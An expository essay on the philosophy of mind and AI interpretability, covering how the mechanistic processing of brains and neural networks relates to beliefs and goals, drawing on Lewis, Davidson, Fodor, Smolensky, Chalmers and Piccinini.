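# The semantics problem: how processing in brains and neural networks relates to beliefs and goals

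## Syntax, semantics and the question about minds

The semantics problem is the question of how a description of a system as a mechanism relates to a description of it as having beliefs and goals. A brain or an artificial neural network (a program of many simple connected units whose connection strengths change during training) has states, and fixed rules take it from one state to the next. The same system may also believe some things and want others, and both descriptions can be true at once. But a full record of which cells fired in a person's brain would not list the person's beliefs, such as the belief that a door is open, and there is no agreed method for inferring them from the record. Philosophers have mostly discussed this problem as it applies to people. Researchers who study the insides of AI systems now face a practical version of it, since they can read every number in a network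 and still not know what goals, if any, it has.

Logic is a good place to start, because there the two descriptions come apart cleanly.

### A language with two names

Take a formal language whose only marks are the names a and b, the predicate G, the signs & (pronounced "and") and ¬ (pronounced "not"), and brackets. Writing G in front of a name makes a sentence, so Ga and Gb are sentences. Putting ¬ in front of a sentence makes another sentence, and so does joining two sentences with & inside brackets. Four rules of proof go with this grammar, where φ and ψ stand for any sentences at all:

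- From (φ & ψ), write φ.
- From (φ & ψ), write ψ.
- From φ and ψ, write (φ & ψ).
- From ¬¬φ, write φ.

The first rule derives Ga from (Ga & ¬Gb), the second derives ¬Gb from the same formula, and the third combines the results in reverse order as (¬Gb & Ga). Anyone who can tell the marks apart by shape can do this, and so can a very simple machine. It doesn't require knowing what G means, and so far G has no meaning.

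An interpretation supplies the meaning. It consists of a set of objects (the domain), an object from the domain for each name, and a set of objects from the domain for the predicate. The sentence Ga is true if the object that a names is in the set for G. A negation ¬φ is true exactly when φ is false, and a conjunction (φ & ψ) is true exactly when φ and ψ are both true. For example, suppose the domain consists of the front and back doors of a house, a names the front door, b names the back door, and the set for G contains whichever doors are open. If the front door is open and the back door is closed, Ga is true, Gb is false and (Ga & ¬Gb) is true. Every longer sentence gets its truth value from its parts in the same way.

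Now let a name the number 7 and b the number 8, and let G pick out the primes. (Ga & ¬Gb) is true again, but now it means that seven is prime and eight is not. The derivation above is unchanged, symbol for symbol. Logicians care a great deal that, under every interpretation, the rules lead from true sentences only to true sentences. They prove this from outside the system, by comparing the rules with the interpretations, but applying a rule never involves consulting an interpretation.

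Even the facts about which sentences are true leave more than one possible interpretation. With two doors in the domain, there are 16 interpretations (two choices for a, two for b, four possible sets for G). Only two of them make Ga true and Gb false. In both, G applies only to the door that a names, but that door is the front door in one and the back door in the other. If the front door is open and the back door is closed, Ga could therefore mean either that the front door is open or that the back door is closed.

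Syntax in the narrow sense consists of grammar and rules of proof. William Rapaport, writing in the American Philosophical Association's *Philosophy and Computers* (2017), also describes a wide sense, in which any collection of things with properties and mutual relations has a syntax, including biological neural networks and the world. To keep meaning out of it, he uses the word "marks" instead of "symbols", and he sets out a system of letters and numerals with rules for combining them. A reader can work out which strings the rules allow without noticing that one mark behaves like "not" and another like "and". The wide sense is the one that matters for brains and neural networks. In this sense, a system's *syntax* is its states and the rules by which they change, described without specifying what any state represents. What a state represents is its *content*, and an assignment of contents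 to states is a *semantics*.

Rapaport goes further and argues that semantics is nothing but syntax, against the philosopher John Searle, who held that syntax alone is not sufficient for semantics. He argues partly that the domain of an interpretation is a set of objects with properties and relations, so it also has a syntax in the wide sense. Granting this does not solve the problem of the two doors, because both surviving interpretations link the same marks to the same domain, and even a complete description of the marks and the domain does not specify which link is right.

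### What makes an interpretation the right one

Whoever invents a language decides what a and b name, but the languages people speak have no inventor, so philosophers separate two kinds of theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* calls them semantic and metasemantic theories. A semantic theory specifies what the words and sentences of a symbol system mean, while a metasemantic theory tries to explain what about a person or group gives their symbols those meanings. The American philosopher David Lewis had drawn this distinction earlier, in *General Semantics*. He wrote that "only confusion comes of mixing" the description of possible languages as abstract systems with the description of the psychological and social facts that make one of those systems the language a population uses.

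The same distinction applies in the study of minds. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) classes the claim that "+" means addition as semantics, and the claim that it does so because of how a community uses the sign as *metasemantics*. Similarly, the claim that a certain kind of neuron represents edges is semantics, and the claim that it does so because of its causal connections with edges is metasemantics. A semantic claim can be correct even if nobody knows the metasemantic explanation for it.

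The second task is harder for brains than for words. In *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, Block (1986) asks what "cat" has that the nonsense word "glurg" lacks. For ink on a page, part of the answer can be that readers understand the marks. If there are representations in the brain, at least some of them need no such reader. Block calls the meaning of the marks inherited and the meaning of the brain's representations autonomous. An account of autonomous meaning cannot appeal to an inner reader of the neurons, because that reader's understanding would need the same explanation. According to Block, Searle thought semantics could say only that autonomous meaning arises from the causal powers of the brain. Most of the theories philosophers have offered since try to explain more than that.

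### Beliefs, desires and propositions

The contents that matter most for explaining what people do are those of *propositional attitudes*. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as that the door is open, and an attitude is a stance towards it. One person believes that the door is open, another wants it to be open, a third doubts that it is, and a fourth supposes that it is for the sake of argument. These four attitudes have the same content but lead to very different behaviour.

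Two of these attitudes, belief and desire, can be given numerical values. *Credence* is degree of belief. Someone with credence 0.25 in rain today thinks there is a one in four chance of it. *Utility* measures strength of desire. It has no natural zero or unit, and Chalmers suggests that it may be a matter of preference between outcomes. He also distinguishes attitudes that are active now from those that are dormant but available for use, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. He proposes that in a neural network, the units' momentary activity would hold the active attitudes and the connection strengths would hold the dormant ones.

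A semantics for a mind must therefore specify more than an interpretation in logic does. The interpretation above gives the conditions under which Ga is true, but not whether anyone believes Ga or is trying to bring it about. Knowing which concepts are active in a system is not enough either. Chalmers points out that if the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active, the system could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a complete proposition might be represented as a goal, a prediction or a supposition.

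Some mental states represent the world without being structured like sentences. A mouse, for example, has a map-like representation of places that can be accurate or inaccurate. Chalmers counts such states as generalized propositional attitudes, whose contents one could describe as spatial structures or as sets of possible worlds (complete ways that things might be). He also counts the states of a thermostat. He says it may have no beliefs or desires in the ordinary sense, but it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal.

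### Solving for Karl

*Radical Interpretation* (Lewis, 1974) is the classic statement of the problem. Lewis supposes that we know every fact about a man named Karl as a physical system, but nothing yet about what he believes, desires or means by his words. The task is to use those facts to "solve for the rest".

The physical facts include how Karl moves, the light and sound that reach him, the masses and charges of all his particles, his whole physical history, and what would have caused what if things had gone differently. The rest consists of Karl's attitudes as we would express them in our language, the same attitudes as he would express them in his, and the conditions under which his sentences are true. Lewis was asking how the physical facts determine the rest. He did not intend the exercise as practical advice, and no one will ever carry it out on a person. He assumed that the physical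 facts do determine the rest, so far as anything does, which means that two Karls who were exactly alike physically, history included, could not differ in what they believe.

On Lewis's account, our ordinary theory of persons determines which attitudes Karl has. This theory is the mass of platitudes about how beliefs and desires relate to each other, to what people perceive and to what they do. An assignment of attitudes to Karl is correct if it fits those platitudes well enough. Lewis sorted them into six principles. Under the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires must give him good reasons for what his body does. Lewis hoped to spell this out in decision theory, where the thing Karl does should have the highest expected utility of the things he could do. An action's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by his credences in them.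 The Principle of Charity requires that Karl believe roughly what we would have believed given his evidence and training, and want what we would have wanted. It blocks assignments that make his behaviour rational only by giving him mad opinions. The other four principles deal with language, for instance by requiring that people generally use it truthfully and that finitely many rules generate its sentences. Lewis preferred to settle the attitudes first, from Karl's behaviour and his history of evidence, and then work out what his words mean. If someone proved that two quite different assignments both satisfied every principle perfectly, Lewis would conclude that he had not yet found all the principles.

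Donald Davidson had set out and named the programme a year earlier. His interpreter has far less to go on. Chalmers describes Davidson's starting point as behaviour alone, which is right in that the interpreter cannot look inside the speaker's head, but slightly too narrow. According to Gross in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics*, the evidence in Davidson's scheme is which sentences a speaker holds true, or prefers true, in what circumstances. Holding a sentence true is already an attitude. Davidson knew this. In a passage reproduced in *Davidson's philosophy of language of the field linguist*, he wrote "I despair of behaviourism", and elsewhere he denied that belief and intention reduce to anything more scientific.

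The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes a speaker of an unknown language who holds "Es regnet" true when it is raining nearby. She does so partly because of what the words mean and partly because of what she believes about the weather. The interpreter knows neither, though knowing one would let him work out the other. Davidson's principle of charity has him assume that the speaker is rational and mostly right about her surroundings. He therefore concludes that she believes it is raining, and adopts the hypothesis that "Es regnet" is true if and only if it is raining. He then tests this against everything else she says, revising his account of her beliefs and meanings together until it is stable. Lewis regarded this as one part of his own problem and doubted that it could stand alone, because it relies heavily on speech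 and gives little weight to what the speaker does when silent. The objection is stronger for systems that do not speak at all.

Chalmers adds a third version for computers. It starts from computational facts (for a neural network, its structure, connection strengths, activity, inputs, outputs and history) and relevant facts about the environment. The task is again to solve for the attitudes, and Chalmers would like a running record of them, which he calls thought logging. This version is closer to practical work than the thought experiment about Karl, because engineers can have nearly complete knowledge of the computation. But they lack a theory for deriving the attitudes from it.

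### A device and a door

A very small machine illustrates the difficulty. It stores a single number, x, which starts at 0. A sensor reports "open" or "closed" about a door that doesn't move during the reading, and each report is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. The machine's entire syntax is to add 1.386 to x for each "open", subtract 1.386 for each "closed", and push the door shut if x is above 0 when the reading ends.

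The number 1.386 is the natural logarithm of 4, and it has a reason behind it. An open door produces the report "open" with probability 0.8 and a closed door produces it with probability 0.2, so the report is four times as likely if the door is open. By Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities on new evidence, it multiplies the odds that the door is open by 4. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If the odds were even at the start, then

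x = ln( p / (1 − p) ), or equivalently p = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)),

where p is the probability that the door is open given the reports so far. After one "open", p is 0.8. After a second it is about 0.94, and a "closed" then brings it back to 0.8.

We could interpret x as the device's credence that the door is open, and say that the device wants the door shut. This interpretation is consistent with decision theory. Suppose the device gets a utility of 1 for pushing an open door, −1 for pushing a closed one and 0 for doing nothing. If p is the probability that the door is open, pushing has an expected utility of p − (1 − p), which is above 0 exactly when x is. This interpretation is an example of an *interpretation map*, a function from the states of a system to contents, probabilities or goals. It is much harder to say what would make such a map correct than to write one down.

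Much of the map depends on things outside the device. If we connected the input wire to a sensor that detects, with the same accuracy, whether a lamp is on, the device would run through the same values of x by the same rules. But it would push when the lamp is probably on, and x would no longer have anything to do with whether a door is open. Chalmers's clause about the environment is meant for cases like this.

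Mistakes raise a similar question. Suppose the door is open and the sensor makes three reports. In 89.6% of cases at least two are right, and the device pushes. In the other 10.4%, x ends below 0 and the door stays open. The device has still added and subtracted exactly as its rules require, so nothing has gone wrong under the mechanical description, and the device has made a mistake only if x is about the door.

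Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, considers a mass-produced pocket calculator in which a certain hardware state counts as having a particular number in register 17. If that state doesn't play its usual role in one defective unit, we would still say that the number is in the register, because that is what the state is for in calculators of that model. Lewis suggests that the right interpretation of Karl, the person being interpreted, is similarly the one that the best overall scheme for his kind assigns to him. The same reasoning applies to a door device with a crossed wire, so that "open" subtracts from x and "closed" adds to it. If the device came off a production line of normal ones, x above 0 still represents an open door, and this unit is usually wrong. If someone built it as a one-off, x above 0 might just as well represent a closed door, and the unit is usually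 right. What one machine believes would then depend partly on how other machines work. Lewis acknowledged the appeal of the opposite view, that what Karl's states represent shouldn't depend on others of his kind, and offered his own view as a compromise.

Whether the device believes or wants anything is a further question. Davidson's method does not apply to it, because there are no sentences that it holds true. Lewis's principles belong to a theory of persons, and the four that concern language do not apply here. If a thermostat has goals in Chalmers's generalized sense, then presumably this device does too, and it also has credences. But x is a single number, 1.386, and no part of it stands for the door or for being open. The sentence (Ga & ¬Gb) has a separate mark for each door and another for being open, and these marks play the same role in other sentences. Some philosophers hold that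 thinking takes place in an inner code with such parts, a language of thought. If they are right about brains, a person's states give an interpreter far more structure to use than x does.

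## What a logical syntax would provide, and why brains and networks may lack one

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor revived the idea of a language of thought in 1975. William of Ockham had worked out the grammar of a mental language in about 1323, but few theories of the mind used one from the sixteenth century to the middle of the twentieth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, Fodor argued that the best psychological theories of his time already presupposed a mental language, usually called Mentalese, and that this was a good reason to believe in it.

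### Sentences in boxes

Suppose that Karl, whose attitudes Lewis wanted to derive from the physical facts, has a Mentalese word in his brain for the front door, one for the back door and one for being open. Each word is a type of brain state that can occur many times. When Karl thinks that the front door is open, a "front door" state and an "open" state occur together, arranged as a sentence. When he thinks that the back door is open, a state of the same "open" type occurs with a "back door" state. The meaning of each sentence follows from its words and their arrangement, just as the truth value of Ga followed from a and G.

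On Fodor's analysis, Karl believes that the front door is open if and only if he stands in the belief relation to a mental sentence that means that the front door is open. Philosophers usually say that such a sentence is in Karl's *belief box*. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains the box, which isn't a region of the brain, in terms of the operations that have access to a sentence. Sentences in the belief box serve as premises for further inferences and combine with desires to produce actions, while sentences in the *desire box* have other effects. If "the front door is open" is in Karl's belief box and its negation is in his desire box, he gets up and shuts the door. If the two sentences change places, he opens it.

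On this view, thinking is a series of such sentences, each causing the next. *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) illustrates this with a machine that writes expressions on a tape. The machine has the same rule that derived Ga from (Ga & ¬Gb), and applies it using only the shape of the expressions. It derives A from A&B and, by the same operation, (A∨B∨C) from (A∨B∨C)&(D∨E∨F), where ∨ means "or".

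For Fodor, this explained how a physical thing can be rational. Our thoughts mostly follow each other in ways that make sense given their meaning, and true beliefs tend to lead to more true beliefs. If the brain's operations respond to the form of mental sentences in the way that sound rules of proof do, they will preserve truth without the brain having to look up what the symbols mean. Some philosophers object that, on this account, meaning has no effect on what happens. Karl walks to the grocery store because his intention is about the grocery store, and they want a theory in which what his intention is about affects what he does.

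Not everything we'd call a belief needs its own sentence. Karl believes there are no elephants on Jupiter, presumably without ever having thought about it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a harder case. A programmer told him that a rival's chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was a useful way to predict the program's moves, but nothing stored in the program had that meaning. Fodor answered that a content needs an explicit sentence only if it takes part in the process as a separate step. The chess program represents positions on the board, and the early queen moves result from the rules that operate on those positions. This answer preserves the hypothesis but leaves some useful belief reports without a matching sentence.

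### What is left of the semantics problem

A grammar would leave an interpreter with far fewer contents to find. Suppose Karl's Mentalese has 100 names and 20 verbs like "loves" that each take two names. It then has 100 × 20 × 100 = 200,000 simple sentences, and infinitely many sentences once "and" and "not" are included. Without a grammar, an interpreter would have to find the content of each of these states separately. With one, the interpreter can work out every simple sentence from the contents of the 120 words and a rule for combining them, and the rest from one rule each for "and" and "not".

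The American philosopher Hartry Field divided the remaining problem into two tasks. The first is to explain, without already using notions like belief, what it is for a sentence to be in the belief box or the desire box. The usual answer is that it depends on the sentence's role in inference and action. The second is to explain what makes the sentence mean what it does, which depends on its basic words and grammar. The hypothesis helps much less with this second task. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it doesn't explain how a basic word gets its meaning, and theories that do try to explain this, for instance through causal links between brain states and things in the world, would apply just as well to brain states that aren't words. A complete grammar of Karl's Mentalese could still leave open whether a certain word refers to the front door or the back door.

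### The argument from systematicity

The best-known argument that human minds do have such a language is based on how the ability to think some thoughts comes with the ability to think others. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. Likewise, anyone who can conclude p from "p and q" can also conclude m from "m and n". Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property *systematicity*. Mentalese would easily explain it, because the two thoughts about love use the same three words in different arrangements, and one operation on "and" performs both inferences. The ability to think about John and Mary doesn't guarantee the ability to think that whales are mammals, because that thought uses other words.

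Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with networks of simple units. They compare their tape machine with a network that has nodes labelled "A&B" and "A", where activity in the first causes activity in the second. The network draws the same inference as the tape machine, but the A&B node doesn't have the A node as a part, whereas the expression "A&B" does have the expression "A" as a part. The labels are only there for the reader, and the network would run the same way with different ones. An engineer could also build a network with a node for "John loves Mary" and none for "Mary loves John". Fodor and Pylyshyn did not deny that systematic networks are possible, but they objected that a network's systematicity would be an accident of how someone built it, whereas in human minds it seems to be a law. Spreading each representation over many units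 would not help, because the parts of a spread-out pattern need not mean anything. They concluded that a network could at most be the machinery on which a language of thought runs.

Symbols don't obviously do better. A grammar might allow "John" only before "loves" and "Mary" only after it, and then the symbol system would be unsystematic too. To explain the law, Fodor and Pylyshyn must also assume that mental grammars aren't like that. Other critics think that they exaggerated how systematic human thought is, or that evolution can explain this systematicity, since animals survive by keeping track of objects whose properties change. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, rejected the view that networks are unstructured, because connectionists had already made many attempts to give them structured representations.

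### Exact for units, approximate for concepts

One of those connectionists, the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, accepts in *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) that people who consciously follow instructions work rather like a computer running a program. His hypothesis concerns everything people do intuitively, such as perceiving, speaking fluently or seeing how to solve a problem. He suggests that in intuitive processing a concept corresponds to a complex pattern of activity over many units, and that each unit takes part in many such patterns.

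His example is a network that turns English verbs into their past tenses. Its units stand for small features of sound, such as a rounded sound with a front sound before it and a back sound after it. The word "go" is a large pattern over these features, and no single unit stands for it.

Equations describe a network like this exactly, giving the next activity of every unit from the present activities and the connection strengths. Smolensky claimed that we generally can't describe it equally well in words and concepts, and that any such description we can work with will be incomplete, merely qualitative, or only approximately right. For example, the rule "add -ed to the verb" might predict most of what the network does, although no part of the network applies it. He regarded the claim as a hypothesis, and thought in 1988 that a serious test of the approach was at least a decade away.

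If Smolensky is right, an interpreter must choose between an exact description of features too fine for ordinary language and an inexact description in familiar concepts. He knew that a symbolic program can simulate any such network, but he did not think this counted against his view, because the symbols in the program would stand for activities and connection strengths instead of concepts.

### "Ann loves Bob" in four numbers

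Smolensky also invented a way to put grammatical structure into a pattern of activity, using an operation called the *tensor product*. Suppose the pattern for Ann is (2, 5) and the pattern for Bob is (3, 1). Roles have patterns too, with (1, 1) for the one who loves and (1, −1) for the one who is loved. Multiplying each number in a person's pattern by each number in a role's pattern binds the person to the role. This gives four products, one for each of four units. Adding Ann's binding as the one who loves to Bob's as the one who is loved, unit by unit, gives the pattern for the thought that Ann loves Bob.

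| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann as lover | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Bob as loved | 3 | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| Ann loves Bob (sum) | 5 | −1 | 6 | 4 |
| Bob loves Ann | 5 | 1 | 6 | −4 |

When the network represents that Ann loves Bob, its units have the activities 5, −1, 6 and 4. Ann's pattern doesn't appear among them, and every unit's activity is partly due to Ann and partly due to Bob. But simple arithmetic recovers both. We find the lover by multiplying the activities of units 1 and 2 by the lover role's numbers, adding the results and halving the total, then doing the same with units 3 and 4. (We halve because 1² + 1² = 2.) This gives (5 − 1)/2 = 2 and (6 + 4)/2 = 5, which is Ann. Using the loved role's numbers instead gives (5 + 1)/2 = 3 and (6 − 4)/2 = 1, which is Bob.

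The last row of the table differs from the one above it only in the signs of units 2 and 4. Flipping those two signs turns "Ann loves Bob" into "Bob loves Ann" without extracting Ann or Bob, and the same operation would work for any other pair of people. In 1990, Fodor and Brian McLaughlin argued that the parts of a classical symbol occur whenever the whole symbol does, and that structure of Smolensky's kind could not explain systematic inference. Chalmers, among others, disagreed, replying that a network can operate on such structure directly, as the sign flip does. Fodor and McLaughlin could still answer that the flip works only because someone chose suitable patterns for the roles. However, experiments on trained language models have since found related kinds of binding that nobody designed.

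The example also shows how a description in terms of concepts can be approximate. Suppose the pattern for the loved role is (1, −0.8), so that the two roles overlap a little. The units' activities are then 5, −0.4, 6 and 4.2, and the same calculation for the lover gives (2.3, 5.1), which is Ann's pattern plus a tenth of Bob's. The arithmetic on the units is still exact, but the statement that the lover's pattern is Ann's is now only nearly true. With two roles, one can correct for the overlap, but no such correction works in general when there are more roles than numbers in a role's pattern.

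This example keeps the verb fixed. Werning (2012), in *Non-symbolic compositional representation and its neuronal foundation*, describes a fuller version in which "Mary loves John" is the sum of three bindings: loving to the role of event, Mary to the role of agent and John to the role of patient. In Smolensky's method, binding a pattern of 100 numbers to a role of 100 numbers takes 10,000 units, and binding the result to another such role takes a million. Later methods compress each binding to the size of the original patterns, but they recover the patterns for Mary and John only approximately.

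Whether these networks have a language of thought depends partly on what it means for one representation to be part of another. Fodor meant it literally, so the brain state for "Ann loves Bob" would have to contain the brain state for Ann. For Werning, it is enough that a calculation can recover the pattern for Ann from the whole. An interpreter doesn't need to settle this, because in either case anyone who knows the patterns for the people and the roles can work out what all their combinations represent.

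### Does a network have separate beliefs?

Even a network with well-structured thoughts might store all its beliefs in the same connections. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon drew a radical conclusion from this possibility in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990). They began with what we ordinarily assume when we talk about beliefs, which is that a person can gain or lose one without much change to the others, and that one belief can cause an action or inference while another plays no part. For example, a detective might have two beliefs that each show the butler is lying, but reach that conclusion through only one of them.

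They then trained a small network to judge 16 simple propositions true or false, such as that dogs have fur. It had 16 input units, 4 units in a middle layer and 1 output unit, which makes 68 connections. The network learned all 16 answers, but no particular group of connections stored the one about dogs and fur. They trained another network on the same propositions and one more, that fish have eggs. Its connection strengths differed from the original network's throughout, so one could not identify the extra belief with any local difference. Ramsey, Stich and Garon concluded that if human memory works like this, people have no beliefs as we ordinarily understand them, just as there is no caloric, the fluid that scientists once took heat to be.

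One reply is that each proposition produces its own pattern of activity in the middle layer, and that these patterns could be the beliefs. Ramsey and his co-authors answered that beliefs last, while the patterns disappear with the next input. Chalmers's dormant attitudes would still be spread over the connection strengths. The philosopher Andy Clark looked for separate beliefs at a higher level of description, which groups a network's patterns by similarity. Another option is to deny that ordinary talk of beliefs assumes a separate internal item for each one. People were happy to use Dennett's example about the queen without expecting to find such an item in the program, and Lewis's principles require Karl's beliefs to make sense of what he does, however his brain stores them.

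The experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the one drawn from it. The network evaluates one proposition at a time and never infers one from another, so the experiment doesn't test whether it could use one belief without using another. The experiment does show that a system can answer every question on a list correctly even though nobody could find the answers by examining its connections one at a time.

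### The current dispute about brains

The language of thought has had a revival among psychologists and philosophers. In *The Best Game in Town* (2023), Jake Quilty-Dunn, Nicolas Porot and Eric Mandelbaum argue that the evidence for it has grown stronger since 1975. Porot and Mandelbaum (2025), in *The Language of Thought Hypothesis*, describe it as a thesis about the structure of mental representations, and the 2023 paper lists six properties that mark this structure:

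- Representations have discrete constituents.
- A constituent stays the same whatever role it fills, as "Ann" does in "Ann loves Bob" and "Bob loves Ann".
- Predicates combine with arguments, as "open" combines with "the door".
- There are logical operators such as "not" and "or".
- Many kinds of inference can use the same representations.
- Representations can have abstract conceptual content.

Some of their evidence is about perception. People can keep track of an object while its properties change, which suggests that they represent the object separately from its properties. Other evidence is about reasoning. If an experimenter hides a reward in one of two cups behind a screen and then shows that one cup is empty, people and some other animals choose the other cup without looking inside. They seem to reason that the reward is in one cup or the other, and not in the empty one.

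In *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought* (2025), the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini disputes what such findings show. He points out that even fairly simple networks can perform operations equivalent to "not" and "or", and that a system can tie properties to an object without using anything like a sentence. He thinks a format could have all six properties, as the 2023 paper describes them, and still not be language-like. The four units above already have one of these properties, since either person can fill either role.

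Piccinini's main argument is about the brain's hardware. He distinguishes a classical language of thought, which uses digital symbols, from a non-classical one, which doesn't. Digital symbols are strings of states that belong to a limited number of types, which the system can reliably tell apart and put in a definite order. Neurons send signals called spikes, which resemble digital states because they either occur or don't. But according to Piccinini, the rate and timing of spikes are what matter, and both vary by degrees. Neurons also don't synchronise their spikes precisely enough to form strings. Brains don't seem to have a separate memory, as an ordinary computer does, because the same groups of neurons process information, learn and remember. He concludes that the evidence rules out the classical version.

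He accepts the non-classical version, at least for humans. People understand and produce sentences, and many talk silently to themselves. Researchers have recorded brain activity that accompanies both. He infers that some neural representations mirror some of the structure of sentences, though in a graded code. Large language models are evidence that this can work, because they compute with continuous numbers and handle human language far better than the older symbolic programs did.

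How badly this damages Fodor and Pylyshyn's position depends on what they were committed to. They defined classical models by two claims: mental representations have parts that combine by a grammar, and mental processes respond to that structure. Neither claim requires a separate memory. Piccinini considers the commitment to digital symbols so basic that its defenders usually leave it unstated, but someone who gave it up could keep much of the original view.

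Two of Piccinini's readers suggested that graded, noisy neurons might together implement a digital symbol system at a higher level. Piccinini replies that this would take very precise wiring, timing and control, and that nobody has found these in brains. Another reader doubted that neuroscientists would recognise such a system if it were there. In 2017 Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied several standard neuroscience methods to an old microprocessor, the MOS 6502, and failed to recover its known organisation. Piccinini answers that other researchers had already reverse-engineered the same chip with finer methods. But those methods depended on detailed information about the chip's transistors, and nobody has comparable information about a whole human brain. His evidence makes a classical language of thought in the brain look unlikely but does not rule it out.

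### Informal syntax

A system's syntax in the wide sense is a *logical syntax* if there is a way of breaking down the system's states that meets two conditions:

- Grammar-like rules build the states from a limited stock of symbols, and the same symbol can occur in many different states.
- Inference-like rules, which depend only on how the symbols are arranged, correctly predict how the states change. Applying these rules to the symbols in one state gives the symbols in the next.

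The tape machine meets both conditions. An *informal syntax* is rule-governed processing that has no known breakdown of this kind. A neural network's syntax is informal in this sense, even though its equations are as exact as any rule of logic, because there is no known way to read its states as sentences. The definition leaves open whether a symbol must be a separate physical part, as Fodor thought, or whether being recoverable by a fixed calculation is enough.

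Having no known logical syntax is different from having none. Showing that a system has none would require ruling out every possible way of breaking down its states, and neither Smolensky nor Piccinini has done that for the brain. Suppose a researcher studying the four units from the table, with activities 5, −1, 6 and 4, finds that a certain signal flips the signs of units 2 and 4. If that is all anyone knows about the units, their syntax is informal. Then a colleague discovers the patterns for Ann, Bob and the two roles, which reveal that the sign flip is a rule for exchanging the lover and the loved. If recoverable symbols count, the researchers now know part of a logical syntax, although the units work exactly as they did before.

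## Whether an informal syntax can be made formal by simulating it

It may turn out that nobody ever finds a grammar in the brain. But a brain is a physical object, and computers simulate physical objects all the time, so there might be a way to get an exact formal description of its processing without finding a grammar first. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The processing in a brain or a neural network is a physical process.
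2. A computer can simulate any such process to any accuracy we need.
3. A simulation is a program, and a program has an exact syntax.
4. Therefore, even an informal syntax has a formal counterpart.

A *simulation* here is a program that reproduces another system's state changes, step by step, to a stated accuracy. The argument is that we could replace a system with such a program and then interpret the program as logicians interpret their formulas. If this argument succeeds, it seems not to matter much whether a system's syntax is logical or informal. The premises hold up fairly well, but the conclusion is much weaker than it looks.

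### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

Turing (1950) answered a similar argument, that humans can't be machines because no set of rules covers what a person should do in every situation. A driver might have a rule to stop at a red light and another to go at a green one, but a faulty traffic light could show both. Stopping seems safest, but it could cause some other difficulty later. Turing agreed that nobody could write rules for every situation.

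He replied that the objection might confuse two kinds of rule. *Rules of conduct* are precepts that people can be conscious of and act on, such as stopping at red lights. *Laws of behaviour* are laws of nature as they apply to a human body, for example that a man squeaks if you pinch him. Being a machine of some sort requires only laws of behaviour. We can easily convince ourselves that there are no complete rules of conduct, but failing to find complete laws of behaviour, however long we search, would not show that there are none.

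Turing added that such laws could exist but be very hard to discover by observation. He had written a program for the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage and answered any sixteen-figure number with another. He defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one. The program was a short, complete and exact description of what the machine did, but someone who saw only its answers would probably never work it out.

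The American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that Turing's reply depended on an ambiguity in the word "behaviour", which can mean the physical movements of a body or the meaningful things a person does. In *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus (1972) accepted that the nervous system obeys the laws of physics and chemistry. He imagined that it might work like an analogue computer made of ion solutions whose electrical properties change as it runs. A digital computer with enough time and memory could solve the equations for those solutions. But Dreyfus argued that it would be processing information about the chemistry of the solutions, which is entirely different from the information the solutions themselves were processing.

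AI researchers such as Marvin Minsky hoped instead to write programs that worked directly on information about the world, by operations such as matching and classifying. Dreyfus argued that physics gives no reason to expect such a program to exist. A computer can simulate a boat by solving equations, but that doesn't show that the boat processes information.

One of Dreyfus's examples is a rule for riding a bicycle: steer along a series of curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed. The rule describes successful cycling, but not what happens in the cyclist's brain. Another example is the sentence "The idea is in the pen", which makes sense in a conversation about promising authors. He thought that a machine with rules about what fits into pigpens, playpens and fountain pens would have to reject the sentence or guess.

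Language models now handle sentences like this easily, so Dreyfus was too pessimistic about what digital computers could do. But this ability didn't come from better rules about pens. In a later essay, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart quoted Frank Rosenblatt, a pioneer of neural networks, who thought it easier to "axiomatize the physical system" and then study its behaviour than to axiomatize the behaviour and build a system to match. Today's engineers have largely followed Rosenblatt. They specify a network's units and training procedure, and training produces abilities that they couldn't have written down as rules. Formalising a system is still different from formalising what it knows, but one can evidently build a capable system without formalising its knowledge.

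John Searle also accepted that computers can simulate brains, in the same sense that they can simulate the weather or the New York stock market. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (2002), he says the answer to whether they can is "obviously 'Yes'", and he separates this question from whether the mind is a program and whether the brain is a computer. The second premise doesn't require the brain itself to be a computer. Rapaport points out in *Semiotic Systems, Computers, and the Mind* that a process can be computable without being a computation. If Piccinini is right that trains of spikes in the brain aren't strings of digits, a program using digits might still produce the same results by a different mechanism.

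### Chaos and finite precision

Searle bases his answer on the Church–Turing thesis, which he takes to imply that a digital computer can simulate anything we can describe precisely enough as a series of steps. But this doesn't establish that every physical process has such a description, which requires a further assumption about physics.

Jessica Taylor, writing as jessicata (2025) in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, defends that assumption. She argues that if no digital computer could simulate the mind's behaviour even approximately, physics would have to include *hypercomputation*, which means computing things that no ordinary computer could, however long it ran. She considers this dubious. Her view is unproven, but a defender of the argument doesn't need proof, because most of physics as we know it can be approximated on a computer. The issue doesn't arise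 for artificial networks, because they are already programs.

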